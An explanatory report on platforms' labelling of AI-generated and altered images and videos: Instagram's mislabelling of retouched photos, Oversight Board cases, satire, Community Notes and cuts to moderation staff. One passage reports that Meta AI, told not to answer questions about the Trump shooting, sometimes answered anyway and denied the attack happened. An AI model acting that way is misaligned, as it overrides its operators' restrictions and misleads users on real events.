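In May 2024, Instagram put its "Made with AI" label on photographer Peter Yan's picture of Mount Fuji. Yan asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, for an explanation and said he had only cleaned up some spots in Photoshop. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024), Yan had removed a rubbish bin with one of Photoshop's generative AI tools.

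With a tool such as Photoshop's Generative Fill, the user selects part of a photo and Adobe's Firefly model generates new pixels for it. Photoshop then adds Content Credentials to the saved file, including a record that Firefly was used. Meta said only that it relied on signals shared across the industry, but PetaPixel's experiments strongly suggest that Instagram used these credentials to label the whole picture "Made with AI".

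In its first test, PetaPixel used Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck from a photo of a tower in Istanbul, and Instagram labelled the photo. When PetaPixel removed the same speck with older Photoshop tools, the result looked identical, but Instagram did not label it. A month later, the site tested more software for *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). The table combines the results from both rounds of testing.

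| What PetaPixel posted | Did Instagram add "Made with AI"? |
|---|---|
| Photo with a speck removed by Generative Fill | Yes |
| Same photo with the speck removed by the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or Clone Stamp | No |
| Photo with a dog replaced by a kitten, using Generative Fill | Yes |
| Photo extended beyond its original frame by Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photo with a lamppost removed by Lightroom's Generative Remove | No |
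| Photos edited with Photoshop's AI tools for replacing skies or reducing noise | No |
| Images generated by DALL-E, Adobe Firefly or Meta AI | Yes |
| Image generated by the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Screenshot of the Meta AI image | No |

Whether a photo got a label depended little on how much AI had changed it. Generative Remove also uses Firefly, but it was still a trial feature and did not yet write Content Credentials, so removing the lamppost with it did not trigger a label. Photographers could also avoid the label by copying a retouched photo into a blank document before saving it. PetaPixel posted only a few files, enough to identify tools that triggered the label but too few to estimate how many photos Instagram labelled wrongly.

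PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) described light paintings by Eric Paré that Instagram labelled after he reduced their noise with an AI program. Adobe's AI noise reduction did not trigger the label in PetaPixel's tests, so Paré may have used different software. The label was particularly damaging for him because his pictures look otherworldly and viewers already tend to suspect AI.

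The oldest photograph in the dispute is one that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, shot on film at the 1984 basketball finals between the Celtics and the Lakers. Instagram labelled it as AI when he posted it four decades later. He wrote in the caption that there was no AI in his photos, according to The New York Sun's *Meta Erroneously Tags Former White House Photographer’s Shot of 1984 NBA Finals*. Souza suspected that the label was triggered by Adobe's new cropping tool, which had required him to flatten the image before saving it as a JPEG.

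Souza's suspicion is plausible, since Photoshop offers Generative Expand when a user crops outwards, and that tool triggered the label in PetaPixel's test. But neither The New York Sun nor heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* reports what Souza's file contained, so the cause is unconfirmed. Souza also complained that Instagram had practically forced him to use the label. The label was gone from his posts when heise online checked.

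### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta changed the wording of its AI label to "AI info" in July 2024. According to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*, Meta acknowledged that retouching tools had added industry-standard AI indicators to photos with only minor changes, and said the old label had not always matched people's expectations. Meta gave a similar account in *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a case study for the Partnership on AI.

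The new name did not change which pictures got the label or give viewers more information. Meta kept the text that opened when they tapped the label, which had always been more cautious than "Made with AI". It said only that generative AI "may have been used to create or edit" the post, not which tool the photographer had used or what the tool had changed. The new name was accurate for a photo with a speck removed, but vaguer than the old one for a scene that was entirely invented.

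Meta made a more substantial change that September. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) quotes the company's announcement that it would move the label into the post's menu if it detected that AI had only edited the content. Fully AI-generated images would keep the visible label. Meta also promised to say whether a label came from an industry signal or from the uploader.

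Photographers who had removed dust or noise no longer had a conspicuous label on their work. But the September rule also covers much larger edits. PetaPixel had used the same tool to remove the speck and to replace a dog with a kitten, and Meta would now put the notice for both pictures in the menu. If someone used Generative Fill to put a gun in a protester's hand, the marker would also record an edit to an existing photo, so viewers would see no AI label on the picture itself unless the uploader declared the edit or Meta identified the fake in some other way.

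### Labelling by process, by degree of change or by deception

A provenance marker records which software someone used, but viewers may take a label as a judgement on whether the picture is real. The portrait photographer Sean Scheidt complained that the "Made with AI" label would make people think AI had generated the entire image.

Souza had drawn a similar distinction two months before Meta introduced its label, during a controversy over an edited photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children. In PetaPixel's *White House Photographer Says Kate Middleton Photo is ‘Fake’ Not ‘Photoshopped’* (2024), he said he had "processed" one of his own pictures in Photoshop without altering its content. By this standard, Paré's noise reduction was processing, while the removal of the bin from Yan's picture was an alteration, though probably a harmless one. Yan's complaint was therefore weaker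 than Paré's.

A platform could base labels on how a file was made, how much its content changed or whether it is likely to deceive people. The table applies each rule to invented examples, assuming that all markers are intact and the platform knows what changed.

| Post | Label by process | Label by degree of change | Label by risk of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape with a speck removed using AI | Yes | No | No |
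| Family photo with a dog replaced by a kitten using AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| News photo with a gun added using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| News photo with a gun added by hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI-generated cartoon of a dragon | Yes | Yes | No |

Labelling by process takes the least work, because software can read markers without judging what a picture means. But it also labels harmless retouching and misses fakes made by hand. In his statement to PetaPixel, Andy Parsons of Adobe proposed a narrower rule that would put "made with AI" labels only on wholly AI-generated images. For edited photos, viewers could open the full Content Credentials. Adobe sells the editing tools whose users were complaining, so it has a commercial interest in this rule. The rule's main weakness is that a small addition to a real news photo can deceive more people than a wholly invented scene, and few of those people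 may open the editing history.

The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act distinguish edits by degree. According to the examples that Rijsbosch and colleagues took from them, removing dust spots, reducing noise and minor cropping are standard edits. Inserting, replacing or removing people or objects is more than a standard edit if it changes the picture's meaning and substance, as is altering someone's body shape or skin colour. The guidelines were not written for platforms' labelling systems, but they would have exempted PetaPixel's removal of a speck and probably Paré's noise reduction. Yan's removal of a bin is less clear, because removing an object doesn't always change a picture's meaning.

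Some of the standard edits could still mislead. The list includes deleting or obscuring a background, which could hide where someone took a photograph.

To apply such a rule, a platform needs to know what the picture looked like before the edit, but it usually receives only the finished file. People find the judgement difficult too. In the main part of the Maastricht audit, pairs of coders sorted posts into four categories: wholly generated or manipulated, partly generated or manipulated, no signs of either, and unclear. They initially disagreed on 17% of posts, even though they had detailed instructions and more time than a moderator would normally have.

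YouTube and TikTok already distinguish media to some extent by how much AI changed them. YouTube discloses slight alterations only in the expanded description. On TikTok's mobile app, users who tap the label "Contains AI-generated media" may see the term "AI-modified". Viewers who don't tap see the same words on an edited video as on a generated one. X's label reads "Made with AI", the phrase Meta abandoned in 2024, and users can't click it for an explanation. If X puts it on a retouched photograph, viewers can't tell how little AI changed.

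Labelling by risk of deception comes closest to telling viewers what they want to know about a news picture. It also covers hand-edited photos and video-game footage presented as real war footage. But someone has to assess the caption, the context and the likely audience, often before the facts are clear. In a recent case, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for relying too heavily on uploaders' declarations and on escalated review, which happens infrequently. A false label also does more damage under this rule, because it implies that the person who posted the photo was misleading people, not just that they used software.

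Users don't agree on a rule either. In interviews for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of AI labels by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, some participants said minor AI edits need no label, while others said every partly AI-generated image should have one. Some participants also said that people could lose trust in labels if they noticed obvious mistakes.

No single rule handles all these cases well, so combining rules makes more sense. Platforms can use markers to put a visible label on realistic, wholly generated media, and record minor edits in a menu. Meta and YouTube have moved towards this arrangement. Deceptive edits to real photographs need a separate check, because platforms can't tell them from harmless edits by the marker alone.

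### The notice on the real photograph of Donald Trump

Platforms can also mislabel an authentic picture because it resembles a fake. On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and the Associated Press photographer Evan Vucci took a picture of Trump with his fist raised. Someone then doctored the picture so that the Secret Service agents around Trump were smiling. Facebook put a fact-check notice on the doctored version and, in some cases, on Vucci's original.

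Joel Kaplan, then Meta's vice president for global policy, explained the error in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024). Fact-checkers had correctly rated the doctored photo as altered. Meta's software then searched for identical or nearly identical pictures to add the notice to other copies. The original differed only in the agents' expressions, and the software treated it as another copy of the fake.

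Entrepreneur quoted the notice as saying that fact-checkers had "reviewed a similar photo and said it was altered". This was strictly true, but Facebook showed the notice beneath the real picture, so a reader could easily conclude that Vucci's photograph was the altered one. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever called this an error and apologised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta says it mistakenly fact-checked image of Trump raising his fist*.

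Kaplan denied that political bias had caused the mistake. His explanation fits the way image matching works, but it is Meta's own account, and he did not say how many posts were affected or how long the notices stayed up. He said Meta had corrected the error quickly but did not explain how it would prevent another.

For a short time, Meta's chatbot could have further confused users who had seen the label on the authentic photograph. Kaplan wrote that the company had programmed Meta AI not to answer questions about the shooting, because chatbots are unreliable on breaking news. In a small number of cases it answered anyway, and some of its answers denied that the assassination attempt had happened.

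Stricter matching might have kept Vucci's picture from being wrongly labelled, but the Oversight Board has pressed Meta to catch more copies of fakes. In February 2024 it recommended that Meta label all identical copies of manipulated media. In a more recent case, it found that Meta's narrow approach to identical and near-identical content may have left a deceptive post without a fact-check rating.

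A similarity threshold alone can't solve this problem, because the authentic original may look more like the fake than a cropped copy of the fake does. When fact-checkers rate an altered photo, they often know which picture it came from. Meta could store that original as an exception and compare each new match with both versions. For widely shared news photos, it could also have a person check the match before the notice appears.

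### Appeals and the missing false-label rate

Yan's label disappeared after he complained publicly to Mosseri, who asked in reply whether Instagram had added it automatically. Souza's disappeared after press coverage. These cases are little evidence of how Instagram treats a photographer without a large following who wants a label removed.

YouTube has the simplest remedy, because creators can remove most automatic labels themselves without proving that the video is authentic or waiting for a moderator. Avoiding the wait matters for news footage, which may get most of its views within a day. But some marker-based labels are permanent, so creators may have less recourse when a marker causes a wrong label than when YouTube's detector does.

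TikTok told California's attorney general that it notifies people when it removes their content, explains why and lets them appeal. Taking a false label off a video that is still online is a different remedy. Kuipers found in 2025 that TikTok uploaders could not remove an AI label themselves after posting. Platforms could require uploaders who appeal a label to provide the original camera file or an editing history. That would make it harder to get correct labels removed, but honest creators would have to keep those files and wait for a decision.

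None of the four platforms in the Maastricht audit appears to publish a false-label rate, and no audit has measured one reliably. Kuipers's 105 unnecessary YouTube labels were on AI-generated videos that did not need one, so they don't show how often authentic videos are labelled as AI. Figures on successful appeals would help, but they would leave out people who never noticed a false label or did not complain.

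Researchers could measure how often platforms label authentic photos and videos as AI by posting some with known editing histories. PetaPixel's tests came closest, but the site chose edits to find out what triggered the label, so its results can't provide a rate for ordinary photographs. A larger test would include untouched files, files with routine retouching done with and without AI, and substantially edited files, and would report each group separately. A single combined rate would depend on whether the researchers counted a label on a lightly retouched photo as false.

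The sample would have to be fairly large. If a platform labels none of *n* independent authentic files, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its false-label rate is roughly 3/*n*. With 30 files and no false labels, the true rate could still be about 10%. Researchers would need about 300 files with no false labels to conclude that the rate is probably below 1%.

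## Choosing between a label, removal and no action

After identifying a fake, a reviewer first has to check whether the post breaks a rule that requires removal. Platforms generally take down fraud, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and false information about how to vote, whether or not it was made with AI. Some of these rules are narrow. Meta's rule on voting covers false claims about when, where and how to vote and who is eligible, so a fake recording that smears a candidate doesn't break it.

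If no removal rule applies, the reviewer has to judge whether the post is deceptive enough, and its subject important enough, to need a prominent label. Satire complicates both decisions, because a joke about a politician may use the same cloned voice as a hoax.

The platforms' rules can lead to different decisions on the same video. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news outlet posted AI footage of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The video had over 700,000 views on Facebook and seems to have appeared first on TikTok, according to the Oversight Board's 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

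TikTok's guidelines at the time banned fake crisis events even with a label, so TikTok should have removed the video. The Board thought the video was unlikely to contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, so Meta's rules required a label but not removal. YouTube's rules required the uploader to declare AI use, but required removal only if the video broke a general rule. X could restrict or remove the video as deceptive media, or leave it up if X judged the risk of harm too low to act.

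### Meta's three labels

The Oversight Board's decisions are the best public record of how a platform makes these choices, because Meta answers the Board's questions about individual posts. The Board chooses cases that raise difficult issues, so its cases don't show how often Meta gets such decisions wrong. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to the Board's recommendations.

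Meta told the Board that it uses three labels for AI-generated or altered media:

| Label | When it applies | How Meta applies it |
|---|---|---|
| AI info | The file carries an industry-standard AI marker, or the uploader declares AI use | Automatically |
| High Risk | Someone has digitally created or altered the media, by any method, and it is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter | Its in-house policy team decides |
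| High Risk AI | The same conditions, with reliable signs of AI use | Its in-house policy team decides |

When the Board ruled on the Haifa video, Meta could automatically apply the "AI info" label only to still images, although it had promised in April 2024 to label video and audio too. Instagram has since improved, and it labelled at least five videos in the Maastricht upload test of September 2026.

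None of the three labels makes Meta show a post to fewer people. Users may see a warning when they try to reshare a post with a High Risk label, unless the post is an Instagram story or a Facebook reel. Meta does show a post lower in the feed if a fact-checker rates it "false" or "altered". But if media already carries one of Meta's AI labels, fact-checkers can't rate it on the grounds of authenticity alone, though they can still rate a separate false claim in the post. An AI label can therefore prevent a rating that would have reduced the fake's reach.

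### How an edited video of Joe Biden changed Meta's policy

Meta moved from removal to labels after a case that did not involve AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden and his adult granddaughter. In the original footage, he placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, where she had asked him to. The clip looped the moment of contact so that he appeared to touch her inappropriately, and the caption called him a "sick pedophile".

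In the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), published that February, the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up. Meta's rule then covered only AI-made videos in which people appeared to say words they had not said. This clip showed Biden doing something he had not done, and an ordinary edit had produced it. The Board found the rule incoherent and recommended three changes:

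- Cover audio as well as video, actions as well as speech, and every method of alteration.
- State which harms the rule is meant to prevent, beyond people being misled.
- Stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and label every identical copy instead.

Meta accepted all three in full. Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden* also cites consultations with more than 120 stakeholders in 34 countries, most of whom wanted removal only for the highest-risk cases. In a survey of over 23,000 people in 13 countries, 82% favoured warning labels on AI content that shows people saying things they never said. This doesn't establish that people would choose a label over removal.

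### A removal rule that ordinary reviewers couldn't use

Fraud should be an easier decision, because Meta's rules require removal. Yet in September 2024 a Facebook video of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game, Plinko, stayed up despite more than 50 user reports, and was viewed over 600,000 times. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, the video used an imitation of his voice, out of sync with his lips, to claim that average players could earn more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver, and the download link led to a different game.

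Someone had also paid to promote the post. Meta disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules but did not check the post itself. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case.

Meta bans impersonating famous people to defraud others, but only its specialised teams could enforce that ban. Meta said this was because someone had to check that the celebrity had not really endorsed the product. Ordinary reviewers couldn't remove such a post even if they could see it was fake. The Board concluded that Meta was probably leaving up large amounts of scam content to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements. It added that celebrities often have other protection against wrongful removal, such as contacts at the company.

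In May 2025 the Board ruled that Meta should have removed the post when users reported it. It recommended that ordinary reviewers enforce the ban, using clues such as a mismatch between the audio and lip movements. Meta neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. It said in its *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), last updated that August, that it was assessing whether the change was feasible and working on face-matching tools for its reviewers.

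### High Risk labels that came too late

Meta's policy team has to approve every High Risk label, so a fake gets one only if somebody refers it to that team. Nobody referred a fake protest video that spread in March 2025, days after former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte was arrested on charges at the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. The footage came from a protest in Serbia. Someone had added chants of "Duterte", a patriotic Filipino song and the word "Netherland" to make it look like his supporters were protesting in the Netherlands.

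The original post had about 100,000 views. Meta's software flagged it as possible misinformation and temporarily showed it lower in feeds outside the United States. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had rated similar videos false, but they did not review this one, and unreviewed posts drop out of their queue after seven days.

In *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* (November 2025), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up, but found that it needed a High Risk label. Meta had argued that the post appeared two months before the Philippine midterm elections, which left time for others to correct it. The Board replied that the arrest of a former head of state was itself a critical event.

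The Board asked Meta to explain its labels publicly, including which events count as critical, and to give fact-checkers a separate queue of posts similar to those they had already rated. Meta classed both as work it already did. Meta's *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) says fact-checkers outside the United States can already see similar posts, and that the company will expand its internal guidance on "public importance" but not its public rules. Better internal guidance may make decisions more consistent, but users and auditors still can't tell which fakes Meta intends to label.

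Meta handled the Haifa video in much the same way. Six users reported it nine times, and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, but nobody reviewed it. When the Board selected the case in November 2025, Meta wrote in *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) that it had left the video up because the video did not break the misinformation policy. Meta's policy team then examined the video for the first time and decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

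In both cases, Meta overlooked the post while it was new and later gave its age as a reason not to label it. Meta told the Board that most views come within the first few days. A label months later would therefore have reached few people, but that is a reason to review such posts sooner.

The Board overturned Meta's decision on the Haifa video and said it should have carried a High Risk AI label. After the Board asked about the accounts behind the page, Meta investigated and disabled three of them for breaking its rules on spam, false identity and account integrity, which also removed the page and the video. Until then the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a scheme in which viewers pay creators. The Board thought acting against the accounts earlier could have prevented the harm. This seems right, because a page that pretends to be a news outlet won't declare its use of AI,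 and labelling one video doesn't stop the page from posting others.

The Board made seven recommendations, including that Meta write a separate policy for AI-generated content, apply High Risk labels far more often and publish the penalties for not declaring AI use. Meta had told the Board that it penalises only repeated failures to declare, by limiting a user's reach or suspending some account features. After the ruling, Meta said it would add a label, according to GMX's *Meta warned to do more to tackle ‘proliferation’ of deceptive AI content*. The page was already gone, so a label could help only on other copies. Meta's statement doesn't commit it to any of the seven recommendations.

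### Labelling one copy and missing the others

In all five cases, Meta or its fact-checkers had dealt with some version of the fake and missed another.

| Fake | What Meta or fact-checkers had dealt with | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biden clip | Other posts with the same video, which fact-checkers rated | A post with a different caption |
| Ronaldo video | The paid ad, which Meta disabled | The post from which Meta had created the ad |
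| Vote-rigging audio from Iraqi Kurdistan | Three posts, which Meta labelled | Another post with the same audio |
| Philippine protest video | Similar videos, which fact-checkers rated false | A version with a song added |
| Haifa video | A very similar video, which AFP rated false | The post in the case and several other versions |

The audio from Iraqi Kurdistan is the clearest example, because Meta knew the recordings were the same. Less than two weeks before the region's elections in October 2024, a media outlet linked to one of the two main parties posted a two-minute recording in which two leaders of the rival party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The outlet's Facebook page had about 4 million followers, and the post had about 200,000 views.

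Meta found three other posts with the recording on pages belonging to the same outlet and its party. These posts had over 1.5 million views in total. Meta asked a news organisation and a partner group to examine the audio, and both found signs of fabrication, including stilted conversation and disjointed background sound. Meta then put a High Risk label on the posts it had checked, but not on the post a user had appealed to the Board.

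Meta said it did not label every copy of the recording because some people might be sharing it to debunk it. In *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, the Oversight Board found no evidence for this concern and called Meta's failure to label all copies "incoherent and unjustifiable". Someone who saw the label on one post but not on another from the same outlet could reasonably have concluded that the second was genuine. The label would also have been accurate on a post debunking the recording, since it says only that the content "may have been digitally created or altered to seem real".

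The Board ruled in June 2025, and Meta agreed to implement the recommendation in part. According to Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025), when Meta decides on a High Risk label, it now considers storing the file so that it can label identical copies. It still exempts posts that clearly condemn or debunk the fake. The Board also found that the label was not available in Sorani Kurdish, although Facebook was. Meta replied that it offered such labels in over 70 languages and would work to add more.

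This change should help with exact copies such as the Kurdish recording, which Meta had failed to label despite agreeing to the same principle after the Biden case. It would not have helped with the Philippine video, because the added song meant that version was not an exact copy. Meta also applies a rating only to the part of the post that the fact-checker rated. If the rating covers a video and its caption together, it does not apply to the same video with a new caption, as happened with the Biden clip.

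People who spread fakes can exploit this by making small changes. Rappler, one of Meta's fact-checkers in the Philippines, told the Board that many versions of the protest video were part of an organised campaign. Looser matching would catch more of them, but it also causes errors, such as the notice Facebook put on the authentic photograph of Donald Trump. The Board acknowledged that Meta's software might not be able to make these distinctions at scale.

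### X and the satire defence

X has no equivalent of the Oversight Board, so outsiders know much less about how it makes these decisions. In the best-known example, X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a video on 26 July 2024 that imitated a campaign advert for Kamala Harris, who was then seeking the Democratic nomination for president. A clone of her voice described her as the "ultimate diversity hire". The video's creator had called it a parody, but Musk did not mention this in his post.

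X's 2023 rule on deceptive media exempted satire that did not cause significant confusion about whether it was authentic. X left up Musk's post of an advert containing a manipulated voice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that manipulating a voice in such an advert should be illegal, and Musk replied that parody is legal in America.

Musk's defence is partly persuasive. No candidate would describe herself in those words, and most viewers who listened to the whole video could have worked out that it was a joke. Mocking politicians is also the kind of speech that a satire exemption should protect. Critics objected that the voice was convincing and that Musk had left out the word "parody". X's exemption depended on whether viewers were confused, so it applied less clearly to Musk's post than to the original.

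Other platforms have also struggled to define satire. Meta's old removal policy exempted satire, and Meta assumed that a video was unlikely to mislead people if it was clearly a parody or showed something absurd, such as a person surfing on the moon. That test works for obvious jokes but fails when a joke sounds realistic or when someone copies it without the context that made it funny.

An AI label would have suited the Harris video better than removal, because it would have told viewers that the voice was artificial while leaving the joke intact. Five months earlier, the Oversight Board had recommended that Meta attach such labels to the media itself instead of the whole post. If X had done this, Musk could not have dropped the disclosure by writing a new caption.

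### How often Community Notes identify AI media

Without its own labels, X relied mainly on Community Notes. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) examined five years of X posts with such notes. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, who summarise the study, 11% of the notes referred to AI-generated media, but only 1% of the posts' captions mentioned AI. Volunteers were therefore far more likely than uploaders to tell readers that media was AI-generated.

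Chrysidis and colleagues also used detection software to identify AI-generated images among these posts. Only about half of the posts it identified mentioned AI. Some of the rest may be software errors, and a note can correct a false claim without mentioning AI. But readers who relied on these posts to learn about AI use would often have missed it.

The study can't show how many AI fakes on X receive a note, because every post in it had one. It leaves out fakes that nobody noticed and fakes for which volunteers proposed a note that X never published. Users therefore probably identify well under half of AI-generated images.

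Unlike AI labels, notes can explain that a picture is real but comes from another war, or that an AI image illustrates a true story. They are a poor substitute for labels on a new fake, because volunteers have to notice it and agree on the wording. Meta took the same risk in the United States when it decided in January 2025 to replace fact-checkers with notes.

### The case for labels and the case for removal

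The Oversight Board favors labels mainly because they protect freedom of expression. Under the human rights standards Meta has adopted, preventing people from being misled is not by itself enough reason to restrict speech. A company should use the least restrictive measure that prevents the harm, and a label informs viewers without silencing anyone. The Board added that removal can create distrust and encourage accusations of bias or a cover-up. A label also lets Meta say that someone altered a video without ruling on the video's political claim.

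A mistaken label also does less harm than a mistaken removal. A false label can damage a photographer's reputation, but people can still see the photograph and argue about it. If a platform removes authentic war footage or satire by mistake, nobody can see it there.

A simple calculation shows when removal is still the better choice. Suppose that *q* is the probability that a post is a harmful deception, *h* is the harm it would do without a label, *e* is the share of that harm that a label prevents, and *c* is the extra cost of wrongly removing a legitimate post instead of wrongly labelling it. If removal prevents all the harm, it is better when

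*q*(1 − *e*)*h* > (1 − *q*)*c*

Suppose a label prevents half the harm a deceptive post would do. If wrongly removing an honest post does as much harm as leaving a deceptive one up without a label, a reviewer should remove a post only if the probability that it is deceptive is above 67%. If the unlabelled deceptive post does ten times as much harm as the wrongful removal, the threshold falls to about 17%. The lower threshold plausibly suits fraud and false voting information, because victims may lose money or their vote before anyone can correct the lie. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so people who disagree about removal often disagree about how much harm a label prevents.

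Some Board members thought that labels prevent too little harm. In the Biden case, a minority wanted Meta to remove the clip because it offered false evidence of a serious crime, which they considered defamatory and harmful to elections. In the Haifa case, some members wanted Meta to also reduce the reach of content with High Risk labels, or stop recommending it, during armed conflicts. Miguel similarly argued that labels should complement harsher measures. A label also does little for the person depicted in a fake. With a label on the Ronaldo video, for example, viewers would still see him appear to sell a game he never endorsed.

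Reducing a post's reach is a compromise between labelling and removing it. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Sekwenz (2026) found that platforms mostly restricted the visibility of content tagged as synthetic media in the EU's database of moderation decisions. But the Oversight Board has criticised Meta for demoting posts without telling the people who published them or letting them appeal. Users can see and dispute a label more easily than a reduction in reach that they haven't been told about.

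The argument for labels over removal also assumes that the platform applies them. More than a year after its switch from removal to labels, Meta told the Board that it used High Risk labels sparingly. The Philippine and Haifa posts had no label, so under the labelling policy Meta took no lasting action on the media itself. Using High Risk labels more often would fix much of this without bringing back the old removal rule. For fakes that spread during a war or just before a vote, Meta could also limit recommendations until someone has reviewed the post, provided that it tells the uploader and allows an appeal.

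## Cuts in trust-and-safety staff and the shift to automated review

A platform's trust-and-safety staff write its content rules, review posts and build enforcement tools. X, TikTok and Meta have cut these teams since 2022 and now rely more on software. Critics say the cuts have weakened enforcement, while the companies say software does much of the work better. There is little sign that the cuts reduced automatic AI labelling, but almost no data on labelling decisions that need human review.

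### Which steps need people

Once engineers have written the code to read a provenance marker, a platform can label millions of files without human review, but engineers have to update the code when AI generators or standards change. Losing reviewers should therefore have little effect on a platform's score in an upload test, although losing engineers could lower it.

Human reviewers matter more when a file has no marker or when a post's meaning depends on its context. X's rule on deceptive media, for example, depends partly on whether a post is causing widespread confusion. Wifredo Fernández of X told a British parliamentary committee in March 2026 that the company judges this by how users are responding. That requires distinguishing users who are fooled from those who are joking, and a reviewer who can't read the language of the post will struggle to do so.

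Appeals need someone to weigh evidence, such as a photographer's original file. Software can find likely copies of a fake, but a person may have to decide whether an edited version makes the same false claim. Fact-checkers, election officials and the people shown in fakes also need someone at the company who can act on their reports.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) describes a fake video from autumn 2025 that appeared to show George Freeman, a member of the committee, joining another party. Meta's fact-checkers labelled it, and Meta showed it to fewer people. Rebecca Stimson of Meta said the company could not find every copy because people edit such videos. Fernández did not know whether X had done anything, and Freeman said the video was still on YouTube. TikTok had searched for it without finding a copy. Fact-checkers applied the only label described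 to the committee, and Meta had already ended their work in the United States.

### X cut engineers much more than reviewers

The most detailed breakdown of staff cuts comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which published X's answers to its questions in January 2024. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, X cut its trust-and-safety engineers, who could have built or maintained detection tools, from 279 to 55, or by 80%. The moderators it employed directly fell from 107 to 51. Contractors did most of the reviewing, and their number fell only from 2,613 to 2,305, so X lost about 13% of its reviewers overall.

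X's first report under the DSA listed 2,294 moderators in late 2023. According to the Daily Dot, fewer than a tenth of them primarily spoke a language other than English, including 81 German, 52 French and two Italian speakers. By the next report, in spring 2024, X had cut its moderators by almost 20% and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. Euronews reported that X had dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish.

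Tonneau and colleagues' *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (2025) found that languages for which X had no moderators made up an average of 31% of posts on X in the countries where they were official. LinkedIn and Snapchat had similar gaps, according to The Media Leader, while YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages.

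### Why the companies' headcounts are hard to compare

In Reuters' *Musk's X has a fraction of rivals' content moderators, EU says* (2023), a European Commission official compared X's 2,294 moderators with the larger numbers at Google and TikTok. But X's figure covered its global team, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), while TikTok's covered people who moderated content in the EU. The real gap in EU staffing was probably wider than the figures suggested. Meta gave a global total of about 15,000 reviewers, including contractors, within a safety and security team of about 40,000, according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*.

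The table lists the main counts.

| Company | Period | Moderators | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Late 2023 | 2,294 | Global team |
| TikTok | Late 2023 | 6,287 | People covering the EU |
| TikTok | First half of 2024 | 6,354 | People covering the EU |
| TikTok | First half of 2026 | 3,738 | People covering the EU |
| Meta | Reported in March 2026 | About 7,700 | EU moderation staff |
| Meta | First half of 2026 | About 5,900 | EU moderation staff |

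The latest TikTok figure comes from Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), and the Meta figures come from its *Instagram reaches 297 million EU users against Facebook’s 264 million* (2026). Both articles summarise the companies' DSA reports.

Platforms also switched to a common EU reporting template during this period, filing their first reports on it in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Part of TikTok's 41% fall could therefore come from a change in how it counts people, although its announced job cuts show that much of the fall is real. Meta's fall of about 23% is easier to interpret because both of its figures should follow the new template.

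### TikTok replaced staff with software and agency workers

In October 2024, TikTok told its British moderators that it planned redundancies, which would let it use technology for "greater accuracy, consistency, and scalability". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) reported the plan, along with TikTok's reply that it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year and that automated systems made 80% of its removals.

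The cuts continued in 2025. In July, TikTok planned to cut 150 trust-and-safety jobs in Berlin, according to Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks restructuring. AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025) reported that a reorganisation in August put several hundred British jobs at risk and also affected moderators in South and Southeast Asia. Sky News reported that agency workers in other countries, rather than software, would replace some of the more than 400 London staff. A letter published in the TUC's *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok* listed deepfakes among the harms that the London team handled.

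The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok how users would stay safe. The committee said TikTok's plan "directly contradicts" the company's earlier emphasis on human moderators, according to The Independent. TikTok replied that its evidence showed moderation would improve, but the committee complained that the company had not shared the data or its risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025).

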